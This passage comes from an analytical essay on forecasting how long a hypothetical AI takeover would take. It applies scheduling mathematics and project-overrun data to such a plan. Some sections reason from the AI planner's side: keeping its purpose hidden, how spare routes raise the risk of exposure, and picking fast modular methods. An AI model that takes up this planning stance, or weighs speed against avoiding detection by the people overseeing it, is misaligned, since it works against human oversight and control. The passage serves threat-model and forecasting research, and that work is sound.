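mean duration = d/p

If each application takes 6 months and succeeds half the time, getting a successful one takes 12 months on average. There is a one in eight chance that the first three all fail, in which case the step takes at least 24 months.

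The coefficient of variation of such a step is √(1 − p). It is 0.71 when half of attempts succeed, which is above the limit that Trietsch and Baker set for PERT's beta distribution, and it approaches 1 as success becomes less likely. Repeated attempts alone could therefore produce spreads like those in the field data. In the example plan, if officials rejected half of all applications and each one took 8, 10 or 18 months, the permissions branch would take 23 months on average instead of 11.5, and the merge point would come even later.

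The formula gives too few attempts if p, the chance of success, is uncertain. Suppose p is either 80 or 20 percent and the planner thinks both equally likely. Using the average of 50 percent gives two attempts. But the expected number is 1.25 at 80 percent and 5 at 20 percent, which averages to about 3.1. PERT's pessimistic time covers some of this gap because it allows for a research project to fail and start again, but only as far as the estimator foresees such failures.

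In a takeover, the odds of success may change after a failure. A planner could learn from a rejected permit and do better next time. But a failed attempt could also reveal what the AI was trying to do, which might prevent a second attempt. The mean of d/p applies only to steps whose failure doesn't alert anyone.

### Whole projects and the planning fallacy

In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect a task to go as planned even when they know that most similar tasks have overrun. People focus on the details of the case at hand and neglect the record of other cases. People who write takeover scenarios may make the same mistake, a possibility covered in a later section.

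Records of large projects are consistent with the fallacy. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* cites Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and his co-author Dan Gardner as saying that 91.5 percent of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) cites Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier as saying that about 0.5 percent of more than 22,000 projects met their budget, their schedule and their promised benefits. These figures are of limited use for estimating how long a plan will take, because they don't separate delay from other failures.

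Schedule overruns vary by field. In energy, according to an article by Laura Hurley for Boston University, researchers led by Benjamin Sovacool studied 662 projects in 83 countries and found that the average one took almost two years longer than planned. Nuclear plants had the worst delays, while solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget. In software, *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that 1,355 public-sector IT projects took 24 percent longer than expected on average. Some do much worse. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found that one in six of 1,471 IT projects overran its schedule by almost 70 percent on average and its budget by 200 percent.

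Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* quotes Atif Ansar as saying that nine in ten data centres are late and that the average delay is 34 percent. He co-founded Foresight Works, a project-software vendor with a commercial interest in the problem.

Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues found that individual construction steps did not finish late on average, but whole projects did. They also studied 746 road contracts in Florida, which took about 60 percent longer than planned (a geometric average). They attribute the delays to merge bias. Construction schedules usually have at least three main paths, and the longest of three or four paths exceeds the average path by about one standard deviation. For civil engineering steps, one standard deviation corresponds to an increase of about 60 percent, which matches the overrun in Florida.

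The match is suggestive, but it doesn't prove the explanation. The steps and the road contracts came from different projects, and the calculation uses the spread of single steps for whole paths, which would vary less if their steps were independent. The team also left out all unplanned steps that crews had to carry out. Such work makes a project late even if every planned step is on time, and a takeover plan without precedent would probably miss a lot of it.

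### Which kinds of project overrun most

The largest recent comparison, *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), covers the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. It measures costs from the final decision to invest until the project goes into service, and adjusts for inflation. The table shows eight of the types.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
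|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Buildings | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |

Cost overruns are an imperfect guide to delays. Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between them for single construction steps. But the types of energy project that Hurley describes rank in a similar order on both measures, with solar power among the best and nuclear power the worst.

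Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the order by modularity. A solar farm repeats the same small unit thousands of times, while most nuclear plants are one-off designs. The explanation is plausible, but their statistical test is weaker than it looks. They had no way to measure modularity, so they counted solar, transmission, wind and pipelines as fully modular. They chose these four types after ranking the results, and the four had the smallest overruns. More than half of the comparison group were IT projects, which aren't physical construction.

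They also found that extreme overruns outside the modular group were so common that the curve they fitted has no finite mean. This means the average never settles as more projects are added, because eventually one overruns by enough to shift it. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports the same for part of the range of IT overruns. If durations behaved like this, a takeover plan would have no meaningful expected duration, and forecasters would have to give a median or the chance of finishing by a certain date instead. However, we can't tell directly from cost data whether durations do behave like this.

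### Forecasting from the record of similar projects

The standard correction for the planning fallacy is reference class forecasting. A forecaster collects finished projects similar to the new one, divides each actual duration or cost by its estimate, and uses the spread of these ratios to adjust the new estimate. To be 80 percent sure of finishing on time, the forecaster multiplies the estimated duration by the ratio that 80 percent of past projects did not exceed. Trietsch and Baker applied the same idea to single steps in their forecasts for the nine projects.

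The method needs similar projects, and a takeover has none. Fusion power has the same problem, since nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), programmes such as STEP, Britain's planned prototype, use a mixed class of fission plants, large scientific facilities such as the particle physics laboratory CERN, space missions and major transport works. A forecaster could do the same for the physical steps of a takeover, but the choice of class would largely decide the result. For example, the expected cost overrun for the power supply would be almost zero if it were classed with solar farms, but more than 100% if it were classed with nuclear plants.

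Past projects' delays already include the effect of merge bias. Adding the most likely durations in the example plan gave 13 months. Applying the average delays for public-sector IT, data centres and Florida roads raises that to about 16, 17 and 21 months, and the full calculation gave 18.3. The example's numbers are invented, so this agreement isn't evidence for either method. But a forecaster who calculated 18.3 months and then added a third for the usual delay would count merge bias twice.

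### How far the comparison holds for an AI planner

Some causes of overruns in human projects might not apply to an AI. An AI planner could check its estimates against every published project record, whereas few organisations check theirs even against their own past projects. An AI would also have less reason to understate its estimates. Contractors may bid low to win work, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the final investment decision partly to keep such underbidding out of the data.

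Better estimates don't make the work go faster. If a planner correctly estimates two years for a job instead of 18 months, the overrun disappears, but the job still takes two years. Overrun data therefore matter mainly to people forecasting a takeover, whose estimates may be too short no matter how well the AI itself plans.

To finish sooner, an AI would have to remove the delays, and it could probably remove only some of them. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) compares two reference cases for the same reactor design, one that takes 72 months to build and one that takes 98. In its illustrative breakdown, rework and low productivity on site cause about 16.6 of the 26 extra months. The other 9.4 are assumed to come from supply-chain delays, because the model includes no other cause. Better designs and instructions might prevent much of the rework,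 but productivity depends on the crew, and late parts depend on other companies.

A takeover plan could also face obstacles that most projects in these databases didn't. The builders of a power station usually have suppliers who want to be paid, courts that enforce contracts and officials who have already approved the project. An AI acting against the will of humans might have this support only while it could hide its purpose, and would lose it all at once if it were discovered. But the AI could use the record to choose its methods, preferring solar farms and standard factory units to anything that nobody has built before. Human projects are a better guide to the building work in such a plan than to the parts that depend on hiding its purpose.

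## How much uncertainty remains when the planner thinks much faster?

An AI planner might think a hundred times faster than the people who plan projects today. That would shorten any step that consists of thinking, but concrete would take just as long to harden and officials would take just as long to answer a letter. The remaining time and uncertainty depend on how much of the original plan was thinking.

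### Thinking time and physical time

The duration T of a step has two parts:

T = C/s + P

C is the thinking time the step needs at an ordinary human pace, and s is the planner's speed relative to that pace. P is the physical time, which depends on matter, machines or other people. The step's mean duration is E[C]/s + E[P].

Two standard rules give the variance. Dividing an uncertain quantity by s divides its variance by s², and the variances of independent quantities add. So if C and P are independent,

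Var(T) = Var(C)/s² + Var(P)

As s grows, the thinking terms shrink towards zero, so the mean and variance fall towards those of the physical part. For the mean, this is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a computation can't bring the total time below the time the other parts take.

Steps that are hard to plan may also be hard to build, in which case C and P aren't independent. The variance then has an extra term, 2Cov(C, P)/s, where Cov (the covariance) measures how far they rise and fall together. This term also shrinks towards zero as s grows, so the variance approaches the same floor, but more slowly.

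### The example plan with a planning stage

Suppose the example plan begins with a planning stage that takes 3, 6 or 15 months at human speed, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its mean is 7.5 months and its standard deviation is 4.5. The rest of the plan is all physical work, with a mean of 18.3 months and a standard deviation of 4.4. The whole plan takes 25.8 months on average, with a standard deviation of √(4.5² + 4.4²) = 6.3.

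| Thinking speed | Mean duration (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 25.8 | 6.3 | 24% |
| 2 times | 22.1 | 5.0 | 22% |
| 10 times | 19.1 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 100 times | 18.4 | 4.4 | 24% |
| Instant | 18.3 | 4.4 | 24% |

If the planner thinks 100 times as fast as a human, the plan takes 71 percent as long as it would at human speed. The first tenfold increase in speed saves almost seven months, the next saves about three weeks, and any further increase saves at most about two days. Even with instant planning, the plan can take from 10 to 25 months.

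In this example, the relative spread hardly changes because planning accounts for 29 percent of the mean and about half of the variance, so removing it shrinks the mean and the standard deviation by about the same proportion. If planning always took exactly 7.5 months, removing it would leave the standard deviation at 4.4 months and raise the relative spread from 17 to 24 percent. A faster planner can therefore have a shorter plan whose duration is less predictable relative to its length.

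Fast thinking saves even less time when parallel branches merge. Suppose one of the three branches is pure thinking, so a fast planner finishes it almost at once. That branch took 11.5 months on average, but the expected time to the merge point falls only from 14.6 to 13.4 months, because the next step still has to wait for the other two. The standard deviation of the merge date rises slightly, from 4.0 to 4.1 months. Removing a second branch would save another 1.9 months, and only removing the last one would save its full 11.5 months.

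### What faster coding does for AI research

AI research has the same mixture of thinking and waiting. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI system that matches the best human programmers but works much faster and in far greater numbers. They suppose it speeds up coding about 100 times, and forecast that it would speed up research as a whole about 5 times. Experiments still have to run, and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next.

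The formula above would give nearly the same answer if coding had taken up four fifths of the time and everything else had stayed the same. But Kokotajlo and Lifland reach their figure another way. An AI company's chips are rarely idle, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code. Faster coding helps mainly by putting the chips to better use:

| Effect of much faster coding | Multiplies research speed by |
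|---|---|
| The company can turn most of its chips over to the best project at any time | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams redesign experiments to be smaller | 1.2 to 2 |
| AI catches bugs beforehand and stops failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Identical copies of one AI share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

These effects combine to a speedup of 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland round the speedup down to 5 and call it "just a guess". Their reasoning matters more here than the number, because several of these effects reduce the physical time that each result needs. P is fixed in the formula, but in practice a planner can use extra thinking to choose a different P.

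Their forecast also goes higher than 5. They estimate that an AI that also chose experiments as well as the best human researcher would speed up research about 25-fold. The same team's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), keeps the bottleneck for coding. Better coding automation matters "less and less" as the company runs short of chips for experiments, so further acceleration has to come mostly from choosing experiments better.

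METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, now provides some evidence from inside a laboratory in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Their summary attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing return has appeared so far.

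This is evidence against the view that waiting time would stop the acceleration early. But a doubling is well short of the fivefold speedup at which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect experiments to hold back a superhuman coder, so it doesn't yet test that limit. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. And software research suits a fast thinker unusually well, because most of its experiments need only chips that the company already has, while a factory needs things that somebody has to make and deliver.

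### Which uncertainty can thinking remove?

How long a physical step takes is uncertain partly because the planner may not know something it could find out, such as which supplier is reliable, or may make avoidable errors and put the work in a poor order. More thinking reduces this kind of uncertainty, but not the kind that comes from storms, machine breakdowns or decisions other people haven't made yet. Risk analysts call the reducible kind epistemic and the irreducible kind aleatory.

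A standard formula separates them. If K stands for everything the planner could learn before the step begins, then

Var(P) = Var(E[P | K]) + E[Var(P | K)]

The first term on the right measures how much the planner's forecast would vary depending on what it learned. The second is the average variance that would remain.

The factories branch of the example plan lasts 8, 10 or 18 months. Suppose half of all suppliers are reliable and take 8 or 10 months with equal odds, while the other half are unreliable and take 10 or 18 months with equal odds. A planner who can't tell them apart faces the original branch, with a mean of 11.5 months and a variance of 14.75. Reliable suppliers have a mean of 9 months and a variance of 1, and unreliable ones have a mean of 14 and a variance of 16. The irreducible part of the variance is the average of 1 and 16, which is 8.5, and the reducible part is the remaining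 6.25.

The value of this knowledge depends on whether the planner can act on it. If only one supplier is available, finding out which kind it is removes 42 percent of the variance on average but saves no time. If the planner can choose, it picks a reliable supplier and the branch takes 9 months on average, with a standard deviation of 1 month. If it can also choose reliable options for power and permissions, the whole plan falls from 18.3 months to 13.5, and its standard deviation falls from 4.4 months to 2.0. With P held fixed, no increase in thinking speed could take the plan below 18.3 months.

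The planner's uncertainty also differs from that of people forecasting what it will do. An AI that has studied its only supplier may know that the factories will take 18 months, while a human forecaster without that information still has to allow for 8, 10 or 18.

Long physical processes can be predictable. Builders know quite accurately how long concrete takes to cure, and a chip supplier knows how long its crystals take to grow. Such processes raise the minimum mean duration that faster thinking can achieve, but add little to the minimum variance. The uncertainty that faster thinking can't remove has to come from things that vary from one occasion to the next, and records of current projects give some idea of how much they vary.

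### How long physical steps take today

A large industrial plan might need chip factories, transformers (which change the voltage of electricity) and grid connections. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports figures for chip factories from Exyte, a company that designs and builds them. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives average waits for transformers in the second quarter of 2025. The upper figure for transformers comes from an International Energy Agency survey, reported in the agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) compiles records on American grid connections for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

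| Physical step | Period measured | Recent duration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Start of permits and design to end of construction | 19 months in Taiwan, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, 34 in Europe, 38 in the US |
| Large power transformer | Order to delivery | 29 months on average, up to 48 |
| Grid connection for a US power plant | Request to start of operation | Median of 55 months for plants finished in 2024 |

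Exyte's totals assume the shortest permit and design time in each region. With the longest, Taiwan's total would rise from 19 months to 26 and the American total from 38 to 44. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) uses an older and much larger data set that excludes permit time. It covers about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. In the United States, the average rose 38 percent over the three decades, from 665 days to 918.

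The IEA reports that the wait for large transformers has doubled since 2021, and that some direct current cables take more than five years to obtain. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear, the smaller equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits.

The time a power plant takes to connect to the grid varies most with its size. Among plants that Rand and colleagues tracked from 2010 to 2024, the median was 18 months for those below 5 megawatts and 56 months for those of 200 megawatts or more. The median for all plants finished in a given year rose from 22 months in 2008 to 55 in 2024. The American Public Power Association says the laboratory's 2026 edition puts it at more than five years for 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half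 of 2026, down from 5.5.

These medians leave out failed projects. Only about 19 percent of the projects that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019 were operating by the end of 2024. Even among projects that had signed a connection agreement by 2021, 36 percent had withdrawn. A planner who needs one particular power plant can't treat 55 months as the median outcome, because many plants never open. The figures also cover only plants that supply the grid, not factories that draw power from it or generators that a factory builds for its own use.

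The gaps between regional averages don't measure how unpredictable a single project is. A planner who builds in Taiwan instead of the United States avoids the difference between the two countries' averages, but still faces whatever variation there is among Taiwanese projects. Published averages rarely show that variation.

### How large is the part that thinking can't remove?

People who expect little uncertainty to remain can point out that the long durations are due in large part to rules and habits. Exyte attributes much of the gap in construction time between Taiwan and the United States to permits and to Taiwanese crews' practice of building around the clock. Rand and colleagues found that the median time for grid studies and a signed agreement rises from 18 months to about 30 for plants above 20 megawatts, the size at which American regulators switch to a longer procedure. Texas, which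 has its own connection rules, connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country, according to a document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. A planner that knew every rule and supplier could choose faster places and methods and avoid the worst ones.

Builders also get faster with experience. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took nearly five years to build its first factory in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) gives about three years for the same factory, probably because it measures between different events, and 1.5 to 2 years for later American factories. An AI that could learn from every builder's experience might skip the slow first attempt.

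TSMC's Arizona factory can also be used to argue that much of the uncertainty is irreducible. TSMC was already among the most experienced builders of chip plants, yet labour problems, soaring costs and cultural barriers delayed the factory for years. The company learned how to build there by doing it. If that kind of knowledge isn't written down anywhere, a planner can't get it by thinking, at any speed.

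Many waits also depend on a queue that the planner doesn't control. A buyer can't hurry a transformer that a factory hasn't started, and building more transformer factories takes years. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), an executive at Hitachi Energy, which makes transformers, says the machines needed to expand production take two to four years to obtain. The time needed to train engineers is another limit. The IEA still names permitting as the main cause of delay in transmission projects, so the longest wait is often for other people to decide something. Grid operators are using AI to speed up their connection studies, according to the American Public Power Association, but this shortens only the analysis part of the wait.

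Shocks are another source of uncertainty. VerWey describes a February 2021 grid failure in Texas that shut down Samsung, NXP and Infineon chip factories for several weeks and cost Samsung alone more than $270 million. In Taiwan, a record drought forced the government to step in to keep chipmakers supplied with water. A better planner can prepare for such events with water tanks and generators, but can't predict the month in which they will happen.

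There is stronger evidence that thinking could shorten physical steps than that it could make them predictable. Large differences between places, and between first and later factories, show that current averages are far above any physical minimum. But the variance floor depends on how much a well-informed builder's projects still vary, and none of these sources measures that. The field data on single steps show wide variation, but those builders were not perfectly informed, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from ignorance and how much from chance.

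The remaining uncertainty also depends heavily on the stage of the plan. An AI that already had its own factories, power stations and robots could avoid most queues and permits, so its delays would come mainly from breakdowns, weather and opponents. But it would have to get its first factories from the existing economy, where it would need the same transformers and permits as everyone else. The early part of a takeover plan would therefore probably keep most of its present uncertainty in duration, however fast the planner thinks. A faster planner could still change course sooner when a delay appeared.

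## Can spare routes and quick re-planning cancel the delay?

Merge bias arises only because the plan needs every branch. A capable planner might avoid that need by ordering the same machines from two suppliers, building more generating capacity than it needs, or sending extra crews to whichever branch falls behind. Each remedy shortens the example plan considerably, but each has a drawback.

### When the earliest finisher counts

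*Makespan Minimization with OR-Precedence Constraints*, a 2019 paper on scheduling, distinguishes AND-precedence, where a job has to wait for all its predecessors, from OR-precedence, where any one of them is enough. Every merge point so far has been of the AND kind. With OR-precedence the earliest arrival sets the time, and the inequality behind merge bias reverses:

E[min(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≤ min(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

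The earliest arrival is never later than the arrival by any particular route, so its mean can't exceed the mean of any route.

Suppose the planner pursues two independent routes to a power supply and needs only one to succeed, with each taking 8, 10 or 18 months with the usual probabilities. Both take 18 months with probability 1/16, and at least one takes 8 months with probability 7/16. In the remaining 8/16 of cases, the earlier route takes 10 months. The mean is (8 × 7 + 10 × 8 + 18 × 1)/16 = 9.6 months, compared with 11.5 for a single route. The saving of 1.9 months equals the merge bias when two such branches must both finish. The earlier and later durations add up to the same total as the two routes' durations, so waiting for the later one adds as much time on average as taking the earlier one saves.

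The plan still needs factories, power and permissions, so the merge point remains.

| Branches with a spare route | Expected months to the merge point | Chance of merging by month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 42% |
| One | 13.7 | 53% |
| Two | 12.6 | 66% |
| All three | 11.2 | 82% |

Each spare route saves more time than the one before, because a second power supply doesn't help while the permissions are late. A planner who protects only the branch that looks hardest therefore gets the smallest benefit. With all three branches protected, the expected merge time is 11.2 months, still above the 10 months a single branch most likely takes. Lowering it to 10.0 months would take a third route for every branch, nine in all.

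Still, this is a strong reply. With six routes, the branches have about an 80% chance of merging by month 10. The expected total, including the final joint step, falls from 18.3 months to 15.0, but remains two months longer than the sum of the most likely durations.

Spare routes also help when a step can fail outright. *Project planning with alternative technologies in uncertain environments* (Creemers, De Reyck and Leus, 2015) covers projects that can try more than one technology to reach their goal, so one failed activity need not make the whole project fail. Suppose a permit application takes 6 months and succeeds half the time. Filing two independent applications at a time raises the chance of success in each round to 75 percent and cuts the mean time to get a permit from 12 months to 8.

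### Plans that need only some of their branches

A planner can also start more branches than it needs. Joshi, Soljanin and Wornell (2015), in *Efficient Redundancy Techniques for Latency Reduction in Cloud Systems*, analyse computing jobs that split into n tasks and are complete when any k of them finish. If the example plan's three branches worked this way, the expected wait would be 9.0 months for any one branch to finish, 10.9 for any two and 14.6 for all three.

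Requiring only two of three branches to finish reduces the delay slightly more than doubling every branch does, and it uses three routes instead of six. But this works only if the branches can replace one another, as three power sources can when each supplies half the required electricity. A finished factory cannot replace permission to run it.

An AI might also have several routes to takeover as a whole. In a book chapter on catastrophic AI risk, Kaj Sotala describes such risks as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things going wrong could lead to disaster. For example, he covers different routes by which an AI might become dangerously capable or gain autonomy. Having more routes makes it likelier that at least one works. They shorten the takeover through the rule above only if AI systems pursue several at once, since a route that hasn't been started can't finish first. Each route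 may also have branches that must all finish.

Deciding which routes to start, and when to drop them, is hard even for a very fast planner. *Minimizing Completion Times of Stochastic Jobs on Parallel Machines is Hard* (2026) cites a proof that one version of this problem, in which durations are random and a step can start once any one of its predecessors is finished, is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a quick way to find the best policy in large cases, but a simple rule such as "start two of everything" may be good enough.

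### Moving help to a late branch

Re-planning can save time without a complete second route. Suppose one branch is unfinished in month 10. It must be an 18-month branch with 8 months of work left. If crews from the finished branches can double its pace, it will finish in month 14. Replacing 18 with 14 in the calculation for the merge point gives (8 × 1 + 10 × 26 + 14 × 37)/64 = 12.3 months, which saves 2.3 of the 3.1 months of merge bias.

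The figure holds only if the planner can rescue every late branch. In 10 of the 37 cases where any branch is late, more than one is, so fewer free crews must be shared among more branches. If the planner can help only when a single branch is late, the expected merge time is 12.9 months.

Trietsch and Baker propose a chart for such decisions that compares each step's chance of holding up the project with the cost of having the step ready early. A manager uses it to shift resources from steps that seldom hold up the project to those that do so too often. They also find that padding a schedule with idle time is a poor alternative. In simulations, schedules with little idle time had more merge bias but were shorter and less variable on average.

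Re-planning saves much more time if the planner learns about a delay early. A replacement route started in month 10 can't finish before month 18, so it saves no time. If a supplier warns of the delay in month 4, a replacement started then will finish in month 12, 14 or 22, and doing this for every late branch brings the expected merge to 12.8 months. A fast-thinking AI might read the early signs better than a human manager, but it can't respond to a delay before there is any sign of it.

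Changing a plan also affects other people. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent whose plan breaks partway through. Even when working out a new plan takes no effort, the agent may do better to patch the old one, because others have already arranged their work around it. In the example plan, officials may have approved a particular site and suppliers may have scheduled deliveries to it. Moving to a better site would mean getting new approvals and rescheduling the deliveries.

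In Tewari's model, the parallel branches that produce merge bias also make damage easier to contain. In a single chain of 12 steps, a failure at a random step forces the agent to check 6.5 steps on average, counting the failed one, because every later step depends on it. With three separate chains of four steps, the average is 2.5. Tewari checked this mathematical result by computation, but it has not been tested against records of real projects.

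AI agents in mid-2026 were poor at abandoning a failing approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats, and they left more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since, so this is weak evidence about what a system capable of takeover could do, but it does show that thinking quickly and changing course well are separate abilities.

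### What the remedies cost

If the planner runs two routes and stops both when the first one finishes, it uses an average of 19.3 months of work (about 9.6 months on each route) instead of 11.5, or about two thirds more. It also needs enough crews and machines to run both at full speed. If one crew has to split its time between the routes, each takes twice as long, and the first finishes after 19.3 months on average, compared with 11.5 months for a single route.

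Joshi and colleagues show that extra copies increase the total work when a task has a fixed minimum time plus a random remainder, as most building work does. When durations vary enormously, extra copies can reduce the total work. Suppose a route takes 2 months with probability 3/4 and 40 months with probability 1/4. Its mean is 11.5 months, the same as in the example plan, but the earlier of two such routes takes only 4.4 months on average. Running both for that long takes 8.8 months of work, less than one route alone. Spare routes therefore add the least work for steps that usually go quickly but occasionally get stuck, such as an application that may be sent to the wrong person.

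Rescuing a late branch also costs money. Trietsch and Baker note that projects that run late also tend to go over budget, perhaps partly because organisations spend more when they expect a delay.

*Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested racing on a small scale in software. AI agents installed what a software project needs before its tests can run, trying several distinct routes at once and keeping the first result that any agent judged ready. Average time fell from 56.8 minutes with one route to about 29 with three, and adding more routes saved little further time. The computing cost roughly tripled. About a third of the submitted set-ups failed the benchmark's check, so the first to finish didn't always work. A planner who races two factory designs would have the same problem if the quicker one didn't work.

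Spare routes help much less when the same problem delays both routes. For example, two power companies that buy transformers from the same manufacturer may count as little more than one route. In the example plan with six routes, suppose the two routes within each branch take the same amount of time in half of cases and vary independently otherwise. The expected merge then comes at 13.1 months instead of 11.2, so more than half of the time saved is lost. Shared delays increase the average wait for the first of several alternative routes to finish, whereas they reduce the average wait when all branches must finish.

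Shi and colleagues found something similar. Five agents running in parallel without separately planned routes averaged 52.6 minutes, hardly better than a single agent's 57.4, and cost four times as much. This may slightly understate the benefit of running several copies, because the default settings removed most of the randomness that would have made them differ.

*The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026), which describes a search for RNA molecules that fold into a given shape, reports the same pattern. If one search has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in a day, there should be an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten independent searches succeeds that day. The formula behind this calculation fitted the results well on easy puzzles but badly on hard ones, because there the searches all got stuck on the same faults. An AI that relies on many copies of itself to find alternative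 routes might have the same problem on hard steps, where it most needs them.

Unlike an ordinary project, a takeover has to stay hidden, and every extra route means more orders, hiring and applications that somebody could notice. If each route independently had a 5 percent chance of exposing the plan, a figure invented for illustration, three routes would have a 14 percent chance and six would have 26 percent. Spare routes increase the months of activity in the example plan from 34.5 to 57.8, but they bring the merge forward by more than three months. They make discovery more likely if it comes mainly from the planner's own dealings, but finishing sooner may be safer if investigators would eventually uncover the plan anyway.

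### The plan that looks fastest

A planner who runs several routes at once keeps whichever finishes first. Before work starts, a planner or forecaster can only choose among estimates, and the shortest estimate is likely to be too short. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose ten plans would each take 18 months on average. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, unbiased error that is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 months. The lowest of the ten errors is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below zero, or 6.2 months, so the plan that looks fastest appears to take about 12 months. Whoever carries it out will probably overrun that estimate by half a year, even if nothing unusual happens. With a hundred such plans, the fastest would appear to take 8 months.

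Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the choice isn't bad. All ten plans are equally good here, so picking the one with the lowest estimate does no harm, but the estimate is wrong. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the effect from Jensen's inequality, which also explains merge bias.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the plans' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. The figures below convert theirs to months, assuming estimation errors of 4 months.

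| True gap between neighbouring plans (months) | Chance of picking the truly shortest | Average shortfall in the chosen plan's estimate (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in three | 3.4 |
| 4 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.8 |
| 12 | 98% | 0.3 |

The correction was necessary because the original paper had understated the shortfall, giving less than half the correct value for a gap of one standard error. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same dependence in online experiments at Meta, where the bias grows with measurement noise and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

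The usual remedy is to move each plan's estimate towards the average for all the plans, and to move it further when the estimates are noisier. The right correction also depends on what the estimate is for. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the chosen option's estimate from regret, which is the loss from not choosing the option that was actually best. Someone forecasting how long a takeover would take cares about that error, while the AI planning it cares more about regret.

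### Plans the analyst hasn't seen

However, an analyst sees only some of the available plans, and a more capable planner might know a shorter one. An estimate based on ten human ideas would then be too long, even if the analyst had corrected it carefully.

One calculation can include both effects. Suppose the true mean durations of all possible plans are normally distributed around 18 months. The analyst estimates ten of these plans, with the same 4-month error as before. The planner chooses from a hundred and knows the true mean duration of each, an assumption that favors the planner.

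| Real spread between plans (standard deviation, months) | Analyst's shortest estimate | True mean of the plan behind that estimate | Planner's best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 16.6 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 13.6 | 8.0 |

When the plans' true durations hardly differ, unseen plans don't help and the analyst's shortest estimate is far too short. When the spread in true durations is about three quarters of the estimation error, the time saved by unseen plans nearly cancels the analyst's underestimate. With a larger spread, the planner's best plan is faster than even the analyst's over-optimistic estimate. A planner with the analyst's 4-month error would do worse, because it too would tend to pick plans whose durations it had underestimated. With a true spread of 4 months, the plan it chose from a hundred would take 10.9 months on average,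 and it would need more than 500 plans to match the analyst's estimate of 9.3 months.

So the answer depends on how much the available plans differ, how many the analyst has missed, and how accurately the planner can judge them. The large gaps in construction time between chip factories in Taiwan and the United States suggest that ways of building something can differ by far more than a few months. But if every fast plan needs the same scarce electrical transformers, having a hundred plans instead of ten won't shorten the wait for them.

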